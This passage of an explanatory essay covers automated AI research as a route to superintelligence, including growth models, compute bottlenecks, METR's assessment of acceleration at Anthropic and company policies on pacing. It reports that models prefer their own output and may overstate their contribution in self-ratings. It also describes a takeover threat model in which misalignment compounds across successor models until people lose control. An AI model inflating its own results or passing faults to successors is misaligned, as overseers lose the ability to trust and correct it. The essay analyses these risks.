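Nobody knew what level of capability would be dangerous, but while models could manage only tasks of a few minutes, trends made it reasonable to be fairly confident that they were well below that level and would stay there for a while. Cotra wrote in early 2026 that, for the first time, she saw no solid trend she could extrapolate to say that full automation of AI research would not happen soon. She still thought such automation was much more likely over the following three to five years than in 2026.

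## Automated AI research as the new route to superintelligence

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of the researchers and engineers who build AI. Many copies of a model propose changes, write code and run experiments on a company's chips. The company uses the results to train a new model, and copies of that model take over the research. If each model is a better researcher than the last, the cycle can speed up.

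Automated AI research is a form of recursive self-improvement in which the improvement appears in a successor, after a new training run. The seed AI that Yudkowsky described would instead edit itself. People already do every step of AI research, so AI can take it over a piece at a time.

### Drexler's argument

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, described this route when language models could do almost none of the work. He argued that advances in AI will make it possible to automate any human task bit by bit. Since the parts of AI research that machines can't yet do are human tasks, he concluded that AI will eventually automate all of AI research.

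The conclusion follows, but the first step assumes most of what a sceptic would dispute. Someone who doubts that AI can acquire good research judgment won't grant that it can automate every task. The argument is still useful to people who expect AI to do all human work, because they must then expect it to do AI research too, without also having to assume that a machine will understand its own code.

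Drexler thought that building a self-transforming agent would make AI research harder to automate. AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips, none of which requires a system that can do everything. Combining these tasks in one agent doesn't make them easier, and requiring the agent to act independently makes the work harder. Developers also gain more by pooling experience centrally than by letting each copy of a system modify itself. A company with self-driving cars, for example, can learn from millions of miles of driving a day and send every car the same upgrade.

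He could point to only modest automation. Programs tuned training settings, found better rules for adjusting weights and searched for better network layouts, but people had to define the options to search. He expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time, but thought faster testing of human ideas would still speed up research. He complained that people who thought an intelligence explosion could not start without a self-improving agent had become complacent.

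He also thought this route would be easier to control. Developers could test a fixed product before releasing it, and people could supervise how AI was applied without slowing the basic research. But he warned that accidents, misuse and economic disruption might come sooner than people expected.

Drexler was largely right about how AI research would be automated, but less so about which systems would do the work. He expected many specialised systems, with general agents as an optional product. Companies instead give most of the work to general models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents, and an automated Claude reviewer that checks code mostly written by Claude. Drexler hoped that safety would come partly from distinct systems criticising one another. If the designer, the tester and the reviewer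 are copies of one model, they may share blind spots or bad aims.

### A model of the feedback loop

Drexler didn't estimate how fast the loop would run. In a 2025 paper for the research organization Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether full automation would cause a software intelligence explosion, meaning one driven by better algorithms alone, on a fixed stock of chips. They and other researchers use a model from the economics of growth:

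growth rate of A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of software, which can be measured by how much a given amount of computing power achieves. R is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ accounts for researchers getting in one another's way. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β accounts for ideas becoming harder to find as software improves.

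While people do the research, R depends on how many of them a company can hire. Once AI does all of it, R depends on A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing R with A gives

growth rate of A = θ · A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

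Suppose λ is 0.6 and software takes 12 months to double at first. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(0.6 − β):

| | β = 0.4 (r = 1.5) | β = 0.6 (r = 1) | β = 0.8 (r = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
| Third doubling | 9.1 months | 12 months | 15.8 months |
| Ten doublings in total | 70 months | 120 months | 242 months |
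| Ten doublings, starting eight times as fast | 9 months | 15 months | 30 months |

In the first column, A would reach infinity after about 93 months, so some limit would have to slow its growth before then, as with the AI 2027 curve.

The last row includes an initial speedup because a company that replaced a few thousand researchers with a vast number of AIs would start at a faster pace than before. If software progress starts eight times faster, ten years of progress at the old rate would take two and a half years, even with r = 0.75. In the first few years, a large initial jump could matter more than whether r exceeds 1, which is often the focus of debates about a software intelligence explosion.

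Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, built a fuller version of this model. Besides r, its inputs are the initial speed-up from deploying AI that can do all the research, the distance to the limits of software, and the diminishing returns to having more AIs work in parallel. Their central estimate of the initial speed-up was eightfold, with a range from 2 to 32, and they put the limits of software 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. They concluded that the explosion would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and gave about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time.

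### What is known about r

If research effort grows at a steady rate, software growth in the model settles at r times that rate. Researchers can therefore estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of software by that of research effort. Researchers at Epoch AI used this general approach in 2024 and got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. Davidson and Houlden used a median of 1.2 for AI research as a whole, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

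That range includes both a rapid explosion and one that soon slows down. Much of the uncertainty comes from how research effort is measured. The usual estimate is that algorithms become roughly three times as efficient each year. At that rate, r is log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6, if research effort doubles each year, and about 0.8 if it quadruples. Estimates of the growth in effort depend on how one combines researchers of varying skill with the computing power they use for experiments, and companies publish little about either.

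Researchers' computing power was also growing in the past, whereas the model describes a company with a fixed stock of chips. Some of the progress credited to researchers' ideas may therefore have needed more chips. If the advantage of many new methods grows with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the company would get less from them, and the relevant r would be lower than the historical one.

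Estimates of r based only on efficiency are probably too low in one respect, because they count only how much computing power a developer saves in reaching a given level of performance. Better software can also make each AI researcher cleverer, and a cleverer researcher may be worth more than several additional copies of the old one. Nobody has a good way to put this correction and the opposite one on the same scale, so r is better treated as a number near 1 that could be on either side than as evidence for or against an explosion.

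### The compute bottleneck

In the growth model, more AI researchers means more research effort. But researchers have to test their ideas, which requires chips. A million AIs with only enough chips for a hundred experiments might spend most of their time waiting. The AIs also run on chips, so they compete with their own experiments for computing power.

How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, usually written σ, which measures how easily more of one makes up for a shortage of the other. If labour L and compute K are equally important at the start, a common formula for research effort is

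R = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is above 1, more labour always brings more research, even with fixed compute. When it is below 1, research effort has a ceiling that no amount of labour can raise. The table gives the effect of a thousandfold increase in labour on the same chips:

| σ | Research effort | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 times | none |
| 0.8 | 8 times | 16 times |
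| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| near 0 | no change | no change |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in their 2025 paper *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected data on staff, pay and research compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to researchers' salaries, a company that could easily substitute compute for researchers should have shifted heavily towards compute.

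Their two specifications gave opposite results. The first uses total research compute and gives σ = 2.58, so labour and compute are good substitutes and a software intelligence explosion remains possible. The second uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, which grows much more slowly than total compute because those models keep getting larger. It gives σ = −0.10, effectively zero (a negative value makes no sense in the theory), which would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more chips.

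Researchers can't tell from the data which specification is right, because both use the same four companies. The specifications differ on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. The first is closer to the truth if a method that helps a small model usually helps a large one, and the second is closer if researchers can trust only tests near full size.

In a long reply to the compute objection, Davidson argues that the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run has not grown much in the past decade, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. If such experiments were the main constraint, progress should have slowed. This is a fairly strong argument against the most pessimistic version of the objection, although staff numbers grew quickly over the same period and may have made up for the lack of growth in experiments. He also argues that economists estimate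 σ from modest changes in the mix of labour and equipment, so their estimates are weak evidence about a thousandfold change. That is true, but it doesn't favour either side.

Cleverer researchers might also need less computing power. They could stop hopeless experiments early, get more information from each run, find bugs before they waste a week of chip time, and work out more from theory. Better algorithms reduce the computing power that many experiments need. All of this would raise the limit that computing power sets on the pace of research, perhaps by a lot, and some of it would take effect at once. But the limit would remain if progress eventually requires full-scale experiments.

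Anthropic answers the objection that AI lacks research judgment by arguing that ideas like the transformer arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It says large-scale research progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments one can run and how fast. If so, AI can do most of the work without brilliant ideas, but the supply of chips is also more likely to limit the pace of research.

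A bottleneck of this sort would not stop AI progress. Companies keep buying chips, and AI could help design better ones and eventually help build the factories that make them. Davidson and others at Forethought treat chip design and chip production as separate feedback loops, and both could speed up even if r for software is below 1. But they depend on factories, power stations and suppliers, so they are slower and would be much easier for people outside the company to see.

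### Tasks that AI can't take over

Both the growth model and the compute debate usually assume that AI does all of the research. If people keep even a small part of it, that part can set the pace. Anthropic calls this Amdahl's law, after a rule about computers. If AI did its share f of the work instantly, the speed-up would be 1/(1 − f), as with Karnofsky's PASTA. If it does that share only s times as fast as people, the speed-up is

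1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does 95% of the work 50 times as fast, the work as a whole goes about 14 times as fast. Making the AI infinitely fast would raise that only to 20 times.

This has already happened at Anthropic, where human code review became a bottleneck as staff began to merge more AI-written code. The automated reviewer is partly a response. It shows how such bottlenecks often disappear, since AI can learn to review code too, but a new bottleneck will then appear elsewhere. Staff also found that they had far more ideas, tools and simulations than they could pursue.

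The lasting bottlenecks may be choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. Anthropic concedes that AI is still much worse than people at these judgements and may need a new kind of network to improve. It also considers that research taste might be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire. Models once failed to explain jokes, and later they could. That precedent gives the idea some support, but someone can check an explanation of a joke in seconds, whereas it may take a year to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing.

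In Anthropic's second scenario, people still set directions and judge results, while companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. If people keep working at the old pace, they can do at most 1% of that work in the first case and 0.1% in the second. They would have to limit themselves to very rare decisions, or accept a good deal of work that nobody has checked.

As Karnofsky argued, AI that only helps people does not complete the feedback loop. R starts to rise in step with A only when AI can take over the last tasks. A company could therefore see a few years of useful but limited acceleration, then a much sharper acceleration after a seemingly small further gain in automation.

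### Speed and warning

Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* gave the best-known definition of a slow takeoff: the world economy doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be the fastest economic change in history.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff because AI that is fairly good at improving AI should come before AI that is extremely good at it, and people would use the weaker version. Automated research fits the first premise well, since AI is taking over the work in stages, but it fits the second less well because a company can use its best models for research before selling them.

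In the fastest case in the growth table, ten doublings take nine months. If the world economy were growing at 3% a year when those nine months began, no four-year doubling would have happened yet, and there would be little time for one afterwards. The takeoff would probably be fast by Christiano's definition, even though software improved smoothly throughout. People inside the company could see that steady improvement, but someone watching GDP might see nothing unusual until the AI was already far beyond human ability.

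This matters because much of the hope in a gradual takeoff is that people will see weaker AIs misbehave and learn to correct them. Automated research would still produce these weaker AIs, but each might be the newest model for only a few weeks. Safety researchers could use AI to get more done in that time, but they would have to decide whether to trust AI systems with little time to study them.

The loop could also make it possible again for one developer to gain a large lead, as expected with seed AI. Deep learning had seemed to rule that out. If software quality doubles every 12 months, a company six months ahead of its rival has software about 1.4 times as good. If it doubled every month, the same lead would make the software 64 times as good. Hanson's reply still applies, since ideas leak, staff change jobs, and a rival with more chips could catch up. But ideas would have to leak within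 weeks to keep the companies close.

Drexler suggested treating the automation of AI research as a leading indicator of acceleration. This is sensible because the share of research that AI does will change before economic statistics do. However, only the companies know that share, and they decide when to publish it. In a December 2025 post, OpenAI described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers don't share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

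### The laboratories make the argument themselves

For decades the people who warned of an intelligence explosion mostly worked outside the companies building AI. In 2026 the companies began to make the argument themselves. In a June piece for Anthropic, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark define recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. They write that this has not happened and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

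They describe three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls because scaling can't produce good judgment, or because chips and energy run short. They think this is unlikely, since none of the trends they can measure has slowed yet. In the second, which they think is probably where things are heading, AI does most of the development while people set the direction. In the third, AI builds its own successors, and the pace of progress depends entirely on how much compute is available or how quickly the AI finds more efficient algorithms.

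Most of the dispute about speed is over which side of that "or" is right. If compute is the limit, progress depends on chip production. If better algorithms can substitute for chips, progress could be far faster, and r becomes the most important number to estimate. Favaro and Clark don't choose between the two possibilities.

They are also unsure what the third future would do to alignment. Models might be good enough researchers to solve problems that people could not, or wise enough to stop. Or the rare misalignment in today's models might compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood until people lose control. This second possibility connects the new loop to the argument for catastrophe, and it requires only that a model pass on its faults or preferences to the next one, not that any model change itself.

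Scientific American highlighted Anthropic's statement that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. The company said it expected to use that option if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thought verification would be hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and whoever continued in secret could take the lead. It argued that a pause by one company would mainly change which company led.

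The tone was more urgent by September, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. He warned that this progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI, and called for companies to improve their models more slowly. His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company with employee-level access, then moves to coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally to agreements with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, quickly said they agreed with his assessment, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic boss Amodei calls for AI slowdown*.

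Anthropic wrote in June that recursive self-improvement (RSI) had not arrived, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that it was starting to happen across the industry. The statements are compatible because Anthropic and Amodei use the term differently. Amodei applies it to any use of AI to improve the next generation of AI, even tuning the arithmetic on a chip, in a passage from his November essay quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He calls the extreme case, with no human intervention or understanding, "full RSI", and says that AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon.

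These statements are decent evidence of what the companies' leaders expect, since they have seen models and internal data that outsiders have not, but weaker evidence that the leaders are right. A company that sells AI and is raising money has a reason to say its products can almost replace its own researchers, and Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of hype. But a wish to advertise doesn't easily explain why a company would ask governments to limit its main product.

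How far the companies will act on the argument is less clear. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, a less favorable view of pausing than Anthropic took in June. He proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The main limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own as an experiment.

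Häggström, who wants the companies to stop, finds 14 days almost absurdly short. He calculates that if the point of no return is six model generations away, the policy adds 6 × 14 = 84 days. The same calculation for the proposed legal version gives 360 to 540 days. In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. The law would reach the lower part of that range, and the voluntary policy would fall far short of it. Both figures are probably too high, because companies can continue the research with the previous model while they hold back the new one.

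Häggström's calculation leaves out that the waiting period slows short cycles proportionally more than long ones. Adding 14 days to a three-month cycle slows it by about 15% at most, but adding them to a two-week cycle would double its length. The rule therefore has little effect now and would have more if the loop ran as fast as its proponents fear, provided that companies still followed the rule when each day of waiting set them back further.

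## Measured speed-up of AI research at the laboratories

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomized trial to test whether AI makes programmers faster. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 real tasks on large open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

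That result no longer held by the winter of 2025–26, when newer models sped developers up materially, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR also concluded that its trial design had become unreliable. Some developers declined to take part or held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so the raw data probably understate the gain. Many developers also now run several agents on different tasks at once, so the time spent on one task reveals little about how much time AI saved.

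These trials measured labour saved on single programming tasks. AI companies mostly publish figures on activity, such as how much code their staff produce, while arguments about an intelligence explosion depend on how fast the models improve. A company that produces ten times as much code may not have saved nine-tenths of its researchers' time, and even a large saving of time may not double the pace at which its models improve.

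### Code, computing bills and experiments

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), citing the company's securities filing, put the third-quarter figure at over 45 times the 2024 level. The baselines differ slightly, but code per engineer seems to have grown more than fivefold in one quarter, and there is no sign that research sped up as much. When writing code takes almost no effort, people write programs that they would not have bothered with before.

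Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the eightfold increase in code to estimate how much labour coding agents saved. He assumed that each line was as useful and as concise as before 2025. Every standard economic model he tried then implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. One simple model of this kind raises the increase in code to the power of coding's share of the work. If that share is one third, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3), or twice the research. But the same formula turns 45 times the code into 3.6 times the research, which would mean that researchers' output rose by nearly 80% in a quarter. The assumption about the quality of the code probably stops holding at some point, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

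OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that its research organization ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. Before June, the agents had run for less time than people worked. The median researcher by usage used agents worth over $600 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used over $7,000 worth. By November the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the 3.1 days show how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that runs for eight hours adds a day to the total even if it fails.

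Running experiments is closer to research than writing code is. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, though the company's computing power had also grown. A smaller sign of saved time came from the office hours that several teams held to help colleagues with experiments that would not run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

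### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI announced in a September post that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set a year earlier. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

A follow-up on 18 November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), covers researchers' own views of AI and OpenAI's scores on a capability index as well as activity. Its most useful figures concern delegated tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share that agents completed without human help:

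| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

These are better measures than lines of code because a researcher wanted each task done, but they are still estimates. In the September analysis, an AI classifier judged whether each attempt had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases with unclear outcomes. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that analysis needed at least one human intervention.

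An agent that fails to finish two-thirds of day-long tasks alone is a rather weak intern, but it can still meet OpenAI's definition, which specifies neither a success rate nor how much direction a person may give. OpenAI says that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, and that people still chose the priorities and judged the results.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

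The best evidence on progress itself comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

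METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. Because the data included models that were never released, METR could date a model by when most Anthropic employees got access to it.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The last column below applies that share to each estimate. In the main estimate, progress is 1.9 times as fast as before. AI's share of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress 1.72 times as fast.

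| Analysis | Pace compared with before | Part due to AI, at 80% of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 1.7 times |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 1.1 to 2.5 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |

The figure of 1.7 is the one that Lifland and colleagues used when they moved their forecasts earlier.

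The 95% interval understates the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the interval covers only the error in each model's score, and that the range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

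Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, and Anthropic let METR disclose where the redactions mattered. But outsiders have little to check the conclusion against except the benchmark scores, which on their own are compatible with almost no acceleration.

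METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, but it was much less sure about the 80%. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher at Anthropic said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them.

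It is also unclear whether Anthropic's pace changed for good or one unusually strong model made it look that way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the scores of public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. Adding the internal models' scores makes a lasting change more likely. But Anthropic may have gone through a slow stretch before October 2025, which would make the later speed-up look larger than it was.

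METR disclosed awkward parts of the process. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticized redactions. Mowshowitz's remark that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration is somewhat reassuring. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

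### Did Anthropic cross its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes it as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate reached before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the automation of research is the cause, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

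In August, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The private version of the report was less definite. Brinsa writes that its central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. When Anthropic filed to go public, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, reads the published version as showing that Anthropic has already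 met it.

The estimate of 1.9 is close enough to the threshold of 2 that the choice of baseline could decide whether the threshold is reached. The policy refers to the fastest sustained earlier rate, whereas METR used the average over a 19-month period that may have been slow. The policy also covers overall capabilities, while METR measured well-specified tasks. In Cotra's favour, the first condition is met even if Anthropic only expects such a pace. Her reading is reasonable, but the public evidence doesn't show whether it is correct.

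Cotra then asks how much faster the researchers must be working to double the pace of progress. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. **From capabilities to algorithms.** If growth in training compute supplies a share s of progress and does not speed up, algorithms must improve (2 − s)/(1 − s) times as fast to double the total. That is 2.5 times for a share of one third and 3 times for a half, which matches her estimate. She uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
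2. **From algorithms to labour.** Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, the pace depends on the square root of each, so with the same compute, labour must grow by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. **From the first months to now.** Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed to keep up the pace keeps rising. She guesses that it is now about ten times.

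She means ten times as much work from each researcher, as if everyone at Anthropic had ten days for every day outside. This would achieve more than hiring ten times as many people.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra thinks this lines up surprisingly well with her estimate, but the support is weak because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the developers in its 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI was helping them. METR (2026) had also criticized an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

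Others have doubted much smaller claims. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a demanding interpretation of a fourfold gain, in which AI helps as much as if every technical employee worked four times as fast without AI, even in meetings. It considered a gain that large very unlikely with the models Anthropic had then. Cotra's tenfold figure is for later models, but it depends on a chain of assumptions. If labour is a poorer substitute for compute than she assumes, no plausible increase in labour would double the pace, so something else must have contributed. If the true speed-up is 1.4 times rather than 1.9, the same steps give a labour gain of perhaps 2.6 to 3.2 times before the last adjustment.

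### Who leads the research

Anthropic also estimated, in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027.

Even if AI did that 26% instantly, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. Most of a doubling in speed would therefore have to come from AI helping with the work that people still lead. The estimate comes from ratings by Anthropic's models, which may overstate the models' contribution.

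In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work. No model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task. When Epoch AI graded the work by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. They came closest to being useful when analyzing a data centre, a task on which two Claude models reached a contractor's level.

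*TasteVal* (2026), by Jaffe and Sherburn, tested the narrower skill of choosing experiments and found much better judgment. In each of eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model or person designs the experiments and draws the conclusions, while the same coding agent runs the experiments for everyone, so programming skill does not affect the result. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which would put the models of that month at about 0.3 times the best experts' level.

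If the result carried over to a whole laboratory, its chips would yield more than twice as much information, which would ease the compute bottleneck. But the AI did not choose the eight problems, and an AI can be excellent at deciding which experiment to run next but poor at deciding which question deserves a year of work or noticing which result matters. Epoch AI tested more of these last two skills, and Kinniment and colleagues also found models weak at designing useful evaluations.

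### Naam's comparison with real work

Naam argues that work inside the laboratories contradicts the forecasts based on benchmarks. He converts models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the time horizons METR would be expected to find, then compares them with horizons from OpenAI's and Google's internal data. At 80% success, the converted horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. For the best models as of 1 September, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. He adds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

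His explanation is that benchmarks favour tidy problems over messy ordinary work. He thinks this leaves much less reason to expect superintelligence soon. He also criticizes Anthropic for publishing less than OpenAI while announcing that it may soon pass a dangerous threshold.

Naam lists three replies to his argument, including that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure to convert from and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he has data for. Epoch AI's test gives the second reply a little support, since Claude did much better than GPT-6.2 Astra at real work despite a similar index score. But Anthropic would have to publish comparable data to show that it is far ahead.

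The third reply, that some of the tasks are impossible, weakens his 80% figures the most. Researchers sometimes ask for things nobody could deliver, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea cannot work. If 15% of requests are like this, an agent must succeed at 94% of the feasible ones to succeed at 80% of all requests. On METR's curve, with the steepness Kwa and colleagues found, that shortens the 80% horizon by about four fifths but the 50% horizon by only about a third, so 50% is a fairer basis for comparison.

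Fitting the same curve to OpenAI's success rates gives a 50% horizon of roughly two and a half hours in October. METR's newest figure for public models is about a working week, 16 times as long. Some of the difference may arise because METR times newcomers. On some of METR's own code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are instead for its own experienced researchers, this alone could account for most of the gap.

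Naam's claim about slow growth also looks weaker at a 50% success rate. The March results imply a horizon of about 40 minutes, so the horizon nearly quadrupled in seven months, doubling about every three and a half months, which is very close to METR's doubling time. The calculation is rough, since researchers may have changed what they delegate and the March figure lies below both of OpenAI's time bands. Still, it suggests that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of job an agent can take over at a laboratory, but may not overstate how fast that length is growing. At this pace, a 16-fold gap amounts to a lag of about 14 months.

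### Whether the loop has begun

AI probably makes AI progress faster at Anthropic, and agents at OpenAI now finish tasks they could not finish in the spring. The feedback loop has begun in the limited sense that each model helps to produce the next one sooner. The size of the speed-up is very uncertain, and it would be slight if the lowest of METR's estimates is correct.

An intelligence explosion also requires the speed-up itself to keep growing. METR's main estimate cannot show whether it does, because it compares the average pace before October 2025 with the average pace afterwards. AI also does not easily explain the timing, since the faster pace began months before February 2026, when Claude still led less than 1% of the work. METR's view is roughly that other factors may have started the acceleration and AI may have taken over as they faded. If AI's contribution has since grown a great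 deal while the pace has only held steady, then harder problems have offset the extra effort, as they would in the growth model when r is below 1.

Cotra takes seriously the possibility that the gains will compound, in which case a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the details are redacted. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although staff described "signs of life".

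Repeating the assessment in mid-2027 would help decide between these possibilities. If Claude leads most of Anthropic's research by then and the company's models are still improving at about twice the old rate, the loop is much weaker than Cotra fears. If they are improving at four or five times the old rate without a matching rise in compute or staff, the increase will be hard to explain without the loop.

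## Whether training on human data limits models to human ability

If models take over AI research, they will reach superintelligence only if training can make them better than the people whose work they learned from. Pretraining uses data that people mostly made, and many critics have concluded that this holds models to human ability. This supposed limit is the human-data ceiling, and the argument for it has three versions:

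1. A model that learns to write what people write cannot do better than they do.
2. A developer can steer a model towards the best work in its data, so it may match the best people. But it can't pass them, because the data has no examples of anything better.
3. Larger models need more text, and the supply of human text will run out.

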